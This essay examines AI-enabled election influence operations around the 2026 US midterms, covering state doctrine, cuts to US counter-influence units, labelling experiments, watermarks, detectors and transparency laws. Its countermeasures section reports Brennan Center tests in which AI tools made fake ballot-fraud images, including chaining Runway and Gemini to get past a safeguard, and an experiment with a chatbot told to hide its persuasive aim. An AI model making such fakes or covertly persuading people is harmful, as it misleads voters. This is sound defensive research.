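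The word "warfare" makes it easier to explain why armed forces should care about social media, but it also implies that an enemy is behind every social division. People who disagree about immigration or prices usually have their own reasons, and there is no agreed way to distinguish the damage done by a cognitive attack from the effects of ordinary political conflict.

### What Chinese and Russian doctrine says

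Chinese writers were discussing cognitive warfare by 2010, according to Hanhijärvi. China's military had already adopted the "Three Warfares" strategy in 2003. Under this strategy, it tries to shape public opinion, put psychological pressure on opponents and create a favourable legal environment, in peace and war. The Communist Party also seeks "discourse power", the ability to make the international order reflect its interests and values.

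A newer idea, "algorithmic cognitive warfare", is to use detailed data about individuals to choose messages for them and to exploit platforms' algorithms to deliver those messages. Since at least 2018, Chinese military researchers have written about using AI to produce fake content, follow users' reactions in real time and simulate grassroots support. They have also worried that Western AI tools might have Western biases, much as Western researchers worry about Chinese chatbots. Algorithmic cognitive warfare may be less effective than its proponents suggest, because it depends heavily on tailoring messages to individuals, which has added little to persuasion in most experiments with language models.

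Russian strategists write of "information confrontation", a continuous struggle that includes psychological operations, intelligence work and electronic warfare. Hanhijärvi stresses its link to keeping the regime in power. In its 2016 information security doctrine, Russia accuses outsiders of trying to erode traditional values, especially among the young. Document No. 9, an internal Chinese Communist Party document from 2013, similarly warned against Western ideas about constitutional democracy and press freedom. Both governments describe themselves as targets of foreign influence and use this to justify censorship at home.

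Doctrine is fairly good evidence of what a government wants and fears, but poor evidence of what it can do. Military theorists, like other planners, have reason to make their ideas sound important. Hanhijärvi finds a wide gap between Russia's ambitions in AI and its domestic capabilities, though operators can make up for much of that gap by using foreign models.

### Covert campaigns by democracies

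Democracies have run covert campaigns too. In December 2020 Facebook removed French and Russian networks that had been arguing with each other in the Central African Republic, and linked the French one to people associated with the French military. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described pro-Western accounts aimed mainly at Central Asia and the Middle East. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had also used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines.

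The pro-Western accounts in the 2022 study did no better than most of their rivals. Only 19% had more than 1,000 followers, and most of their posts got no more than a handful of likes or reposts. This suggests that strangers with fake accounts have trouble finding an audience whoever employs them, and that incompetent staff are not the only reason for the poor reach of Russian and Chinese operations.

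### VIGINUM and the American closures

France created the agency VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. It belongs to the secretariat for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister. Its founding decree limits it to campaigns that involve a foreign actor, threaten the nation's fundamental interests, and spread clearly false or misleading claims on a large scale by artificial or automated means. VIGINUM studies public material and publishes technical reports, but it can't order anyone to remove a post. An ethics and science committee oversees its work.

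The United States, by contrast, has reduced its efforts to counter foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda abroad, lost its funding in December 2024, and the department closed its successor the following April, according to the consultancy Oxford Analytica. The Trump administration also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. It cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

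The main reasons officials gave were that the units had helped to censor Americans and that they wasted money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio put the cost of the State Department office at more than $50 million a year. Gabbard called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and cut it as part of a plan to shrink her office and save $700 million a year.

Opponents replied that the government was weakening its defences just as AI made attacks easier. Drozdiak quotes Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue: "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down." *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses* (O'Neill, 2026) makes a similar argument. Shortly before the midterms, CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to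 Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described weaker cooperation with states and industry.

Experts in the field are well placed to notice that nobody contacts them any more, although they also have reasons to defend this kind of work. Their accounts are good evidence that communication got worse, but they don't establish that foreign campaigns persuaded more voters as a result, and no published study has tested this. Private researchers identified the Russian group behind the false accusation against James Talarico, but they can't see the classified intelligence that the closed units could use.

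Access to that intelligence may have improved somewhat by October. Warner and Himes said in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that they were getting better access under Jay Clayton, who by then held Gabbard's old post.

### Domestic politicians and platforms

An agency that looks only for foreign actors will miss much of the manipulation in its own country. In an October 2025 talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro said that most states had given up covert online campaigns abroad but that many, including democracies such as Mexico, still ran them at home. The Soufan Center notes that the White House and other US agencies have used AI-made or AI-edited images, often without saying so. Because platforms pay for attention, people with no political aim also have a reason to produce outrageous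 AI content.

Shapiro's summary of foreign activity now looks too narrow. He said only China and Russia were still launching new campaigns overseas, but the Iranian operation with the invented journalists had begun that July. His broader point does fit the 2026 midterms, in which American campaigns openly paid for AI ads and candidates posted fakes of their opponents.

Defenders of the foreign focus can reply that it protects citizens from their own security services. VIGINUM's founders had good reason to require foreign involvement, since an agency that monitored every misleading French politician would have enormous power over French politics. The narrow focus is sensible for an intelligence agency, but it becomes misleading when journalists or ministers treat the agency's list of cases as a picture of all political manipulation.

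Olejnik complained in January 2026 that, to his knowledge, no state agency or platform systematically identifies large-scale influence operations, foreign or domestic, that make significant use of AI. That claim seems too strong, given the cases that VIGINUM, Meta and the EU's diplomatic service have published. It is more accurate for domestic campaigns, for which no comparable official count exists.

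### How alarm can help weak operations

Publicity can also make a failed operation look successful. Hanhijärvi reports that, according to leaked documents, Russian operators treat Western media attention as a "metric of success" and use it to choose their next tactics. According to CREST, Shapiro said that Russian operators' own performance measures inflate their impact.

View counts create a similar problem. According to a Bloomberg investigation described by Meduza, fake videos about the midterms reached up to 200,000 views on X within an hour and then gained no more. They had almost no likes or reposts, and the views came from fake engagement. A journalist who repeats the view count without checking it makes the campaign look far more popular than it was.

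Warnings can damage trust too. The Soufan Center says audiences may eventually stop believing any source, which some adversaries would consider a victory. But in the same article, it asks how close we are to a "dead internet" on which bots mostly talk to other bots. It cites a report that bots generate more than half of internet traffic, and a sample of 65,000 English-language web addresses, more than half of which led to AI-written text. Neither figure is good evidence of what people see, because bot traffic includes search engines' crawlers and an AI-written page may have no readers. A reader who takes the article at face value might well trust genuine news less. In the experiment with the bribery video, even a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less willing to believe real footage.

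Official silence also has risks, because it can let rumours spread. Himes told reporters that he could at least go on television and say he had seen no supporting intelligence if the president made an unfounded claim of election interference. He could do this only because the agencies had briefed him. Officials can reduce the harm from warnings by being specific. Some did this when they told the *New York Times* that Russia's latest campaign looked smaller than some earlier ones.

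### Who gets to police speech

If governments treat misleading political messages as attacks, they may also claim the right to stop them. American conservatives accused the Global Engagement Center of supporting groups that rated conservative news sites as unreliable, and accused other agencies of pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the alleged pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The court didn't decide whether officials had broken the law.

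Supporters of the closed units argue that the government can track foreign accounts without interfering with what Americans write. That is right in principle, and an agency that only publishes its findings raises fewer concerns than one that asks platforms to remove posts. But foreign activity is harder to separate from American speech in practice, because foreign operators repeat genuine local complaints and recruit people who don't know whom they are working for.

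Drozdiak reports that Trump, who has repeatedly rejected intelligence findings that Russia tried to help him in 2016, used a televised address in summer 2026 to accuse China of interfering in the 2020 election. Matishak writes that two Democrats, Warner and Himes, prepared for several ways Trump might dispute the midterm results, including by seizing on an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence. The White House said it was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and strengthening infrastructure.

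Both sides therefore fear that a government could use claims about foreign influence against its domestic opponents. Such claims can lead to a vote being annulled, as happened in Romania, even when the public can't fully examine the evidence.

### AI companies as defenders of democracy

AI companies have adopted some of this geopolitical language. OpenAI opened its June 2026 report on Chinese accounts by describing its mission as building "democratic AI" and ended it by warning of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The two campaigns described in the report, about data centres and tariffs, had drawn little notice.

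OpenAI said the case mattered because the operators were testing arguments against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. This makes opposition to the data centres OpenAI depends on sound like a national security issue. The contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI also doesn't fit the case well, because the operators were using ChatGPT. Readers can accept the account data as useful evidence without accepting the claims about the company's role in the world, which the data don't support.

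### The case for acting before there is proof

Security analysts often accept that most known campaigns have failed, but argue that a government that waits for proof of harm will act too late. Oxford Analytica calls Chinese operations "low-likelihood but potentially high-impact", because a single piece of disinformation could go viral and do considerable damage. Olejnik expects AI to decide some close contests. Schafer worries about AI agents that can run a whole campaign, from choosing targets to distributing content.

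This argument is stronger than it may look, because an effect large enough to decide a close election could go undetected. Campaigns can also do harm without changing public opinion. The Soufan Center reports that in December 2025 an African leader believed an AI-generated video of a military coup in France and sent it to President Emmanuel Macron. That mistake was easy to correct, but a similar one might be harder to correct during a border clash.

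But the same reasoning could justify almost any measure. Suppose an office costs $50 million a year and removes a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that would cost $50 billion. It would break even (0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million). If it removed only a 0.01% chance, it would return a tenth of its cost. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much such an office would reduce the risk or what the disaster would cost, and the calculation leaves out any harm to free speech or public trust.

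Acting early is therefore easiest to defend when the measure is cheap, limited and reversible. A small team that publishes evidence about foreign accounts meets those conditions much better than a power to remove posts or cancel elections. The case for acting early also depends on which security claim a government is acting on, because the evidence for common claims varies widely.

| Common claim | Main kinds of evidence | Strength |
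|---|---|---|
| Foreign states use generative AI in covert campaigns, which lets them produce more | Companies' account records, matching posts found online, one site's output before and after it adopted AI | Strong on use, moderate on the increase in output |
| AI makes these campaigns more persuasive | Experiments in which people had to read the message or were paid to talk | Weak for posts and articles; good for conversations, but few known campaigns have used them |
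| Foreign AI campaigns have changed an election result | Classified reports, official statements, individual cases | Very weak, with no credible estimate of votes changed |
| AI fakes are destroying public trust | Short experiments, opinion surveys, expert judgement | Moderate for doubts about particular videos, weak for trust across a country |
| Russia has corrupted chatbots' training data | Chatbots' false answers and their citations | Good that chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda, weak that training data is the cause |
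| Cuts to US agencies have left voters more exposed | Interviews with officials and election security experts | Good on weaker communication, no direct evidence on voters |

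## Tests of countermeasures

A government that acts before there is proof of harm still needs measures that work. Most proposals target one step in the process by which a message could affect an election result. AI companies train models to refuse some requests, which hinders production. Platforms remove fake accounts to limit distribution and exposure. Labels identify messages as AI-generated, in the hope that people will find them less persuasive.

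### Labels and disclosure of intent

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

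The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The word "expert" might have reassured readers whom a plain "AI-generated" label would have put off.

Some other studies find that AI labels have a negative effect, but often on how people rate a message. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI instead of a human. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after reading, which is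 better evidence of persuasion because a reader can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion.

Labels may also backfire. The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot in late July 2026. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a policy with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

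Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, by 13.1 with the label alone and by 6.3 when people could also read the instructions. The researchers could rule out that the label alone changed the effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the instructions to the label reduced the effect by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

The two experiments are compatible because a label only identifies the author. In the chatbot experiment, 98% to 99% of every group already knew they had talked to an AI. The label did tell many of Gallegos and colleagues' readers something new, since only 31% thought an AI had written the message when it had no label. But knowing that an AI wrote an argument gives people no particular reason to think the argument is wrong. They do have a reason if they learn that the AI was instructed to persuade them, because this suggests that they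 are hearing only one side.

The order to conceal the goal may account for much of the effect. All the participants had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already had some reason to expect persuasion. An honest campaign's disclosure would contain no order to conceal its goal and might have a smaller effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of its parts. They also warn that people may get used to such notices.

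People who read the campaign's instructions also found its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to disclose their instructions unless the law requires it, and a covert operator would ignore such a law.

### Requests for fake election images

The Brennan Center for Justice tested whether safeguards stop AI tools from producing false evidence of election fraud. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), every tool it tried produced convincing fakes, including a depiction of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

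The researchers had first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for such images. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that most of the chatbots refused because the prompts would help spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them all. Norden suspects Grok complied because the forbidden activities listed in xAI's published instructions for it did not include election disinformation.

In October the centre repeated its image requests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report real safety improvements at only one company. The three clearest changes were:

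| Tool | Earlier tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Some realistic fakes; the fast version removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo | Cartoons instead of realistic fakes; the slower version refused to make the memo |
| Gemini | Images with a visible watermark | More realistic images, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

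The other generators changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article therefore overstates the results, in which two tools got worse and one got better. The longer trend is also unclear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of test cases, but it used different prompts and a different set of tools.

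An operator needs only one tool that complies, so the most permissive tool matters more than the average. Operators can also combine tools. When the Brennan researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots.

ChatGPT's improvement shows that a company can tighten its safeguards within months. Tighter safeguards probably stop casual users more than funded operations, which can use an open-weight model or conventional editing.

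### Whether chatbots recognise synthetic media

Someone who doubts a picture may ask a chatbot whether it is real, so the Brennan researchers gave their fakes back to the chatbots and asked the same question. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. According to Norden, some answers credited the fakes to real photographers or connected them to real events.

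Since August 2026, a California law has required large AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in the images they generate. A chatbot that checks for the mark doesn't have to rely on how the image looks. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots weren't checking. Norden says Gemini did check and got better at identifying fakes. Its answers also became less confident, describing what the mark showed and advising users to seek other evidence. This caution is sensible because an image without a mark may still be fake.

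### Content credentials, watermarks and detectors

Companies mark content in two main ways. Content credentials are a signed record, attached to a file, of the tool that made the file and any later edits. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself, so it survives some copying, but reading it usually requires the company's own detector.

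Those detectors are patchy. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested them in August 2026 with the rights group WITNESS. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

A detector built for one company's images may also miss most images from other companies' models. In 2024, OpenAI tested a detector for its DALL-E 3 generator. The detector caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images but only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin would have to try one detector after another, and negative results would prove little.

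Text is harder to mark. In one common design, the model uses a secret rule to sort possible next words into two equal groups, then favours one group. About half the words in ordinary text should come from the favoured group. The probability that at least 140 of 200 words come from that group by chance is less than one in 100 million. For at least 14 of 20 words, it is about 6%, so a single short post gives little evidence. Rewording a longer text can also destroy the pattern.

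Some detectors look for signs of AI writing without a watermark. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate. Newer detectors may be much better, but real people can still be silenced when their writing is wrongly flagged.

Open-weight models limit all these marking schemes, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can usually turn off the watermark or choose a model without one. Marks are therefore more useful for showing that material is genuine than for catching determined forgers. A news agency whose cameras sign each photograph can show where its pictures came from, which would also make it harder for a politician to dismiss a real picture as fake.

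### Coordination detection and the swarm proposals

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. This method targets how content spreads and doesn't require a watermark, so it can still work when the content comes from open-weight models. Its main difficulty is that fake accounts are a small minority of all accounts.

Suppose that 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of genuine accounts. It will flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,900 genuine ones. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would silence more genuine accounts than fake ones. Genuine accounts also coordinate, for instance when campaigners all post about a protest on the same morning.

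Schroeder and colleagues build on this kind of detection in their proposals against AI swarms. They aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, since they don't expect to prevent it altogether. Their main proposals have drawbacks that they acknowledge:

| Proposal | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Platforms monitor live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits | Swarms could learn to imitate real grassroots movements, and governments could use the rules to punish platforms they dislike |
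| Optional "AI shields" let users label or hide posts that probably come from swarms | Swarms could send false reports that protect their own posts and blacklist opponents |
| Clearly labelled defensive agents post accurate information where investigators have confirmed manipulation | A government could use them to suppress dissent, and too many would drown out human voices |
| Accounts prove that a human owns them | Millions of people lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts |

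Part of their answer to the last problem is to let people post anonymously after verifying themselves, which would protect dissidents better than a real-name rule. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, charities and international bodies would share evidence and publish verified reports. It would have no power to remove posts, so it would be easier to reverse than most of the other ideas.

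Schroeder and colleagues expect politicians and companies to resist regulation, partly because politicians are often a source of manipulation and fake activity can increase platforms' revenue. They therefore also want to attack the market for fake accounts and engagement, for example by denying advertising revenue to swarm content. They haven't tested these proposals, but attacking the market looks promising because working accounts are harder to get than text.

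### Bans and returning operators

Individual cases show that banned operators often come back. Meta first reported Doppelganger in 2022 and was still blocking its ads in 2026. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the Russian operation it calls "Stop News" had also returned.

These cases don't show how often bans fail. Investigators recognise a returning operator by its old habits, so they will miss one that changes them, and an operator that gives up leaves nothing to report. A platform could learn more by comparing networks it removes at once with similar ones it watches for a few weeks first. Outsiders can't easily run such a test. A review of six platforms by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cited by EconoTimes, found that researchers have little or no access to the AI systems the platforms use.

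A ban can be worthwhile even if the operator returns, because a new account usually starts without followers. Rybar's posts did far worse on a small account than on a large one. Bans also make accounts more expensive. IntelEye's co-founder says only a tenth of the accounts it bought worked, which would mean each working account cost ten times the listed price.

Losing access to an AI model is probably less of a setback for an influence operation than losing its audience, because operators could replace the model in a day, while an audience can take years to build. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators seem to have gone ahead without it.

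### Transparency laws

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. According to Indicator, providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable, and 82 signatories of a voluntary code had agreed to build a detector.

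Article 50 also requires a disclosure on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Many propaganda articles could qualify for that exception, since operators commonly edit what a model writes. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are right, telling people they are talking to an AI will do little to make it less persuasive. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots.

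California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after the state postponed it. It covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the law's duties apply only to images, video and audio. Lawmakers are already considering changes. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes an amendment that adds duties for large platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI systems. The duties on hosting sites could apply to some open-weight models, but not to copies people have already downloaded.

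Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that neither chamber of Congress had considered a bill on AI-generated images, except those involving sexual abuse. States have moved ahead with their own rules.

Punishing the people behind a fake can be difficult even when investigators find them. In January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Federal regulators fined the consultant who commissioned it $6 million, but a jury acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges in 2025.

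### Court rulings and free speech

In 2024 California tried to restrict election deepfakes directly by allowing people to sue over deceptive AI content about candidates. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a fake Kamala Harris voice, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post.

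Critics of such laws argue that satire and even false political statements need protection, because officials could otherwise punish their opponents by calling their speech deceptive. They see a reply from the person attacked as the better remedy. In the Kohls case, the judge found that the law covered far more than harmful fakes, and that the disclaimer it required would have filled the screen in many parody videos.

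Defenders reply that a rebuttal may come too late. The false accusation against James Talarico appeared after early voting had begun, and chatbots were repeating it by the next morning. Defenders can also point out that a disclosure rule does not restrict what people say, and that the Supreme Court has upheld rules requiring political advertisers to say who paid. But the court has also protected anonymous leaflets, so a general duty for people to identify themselves would be harder to defend in court.

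This reply is strongest for narrow laws against impersonating an election office or lying about when and how to vote. Such lies can keep people from voting, and officials can check them against a published rule. The reply is much weaker for laws that cover mocking videos of politicians, because a court would have to decide how many viewers did not recognize the satire.
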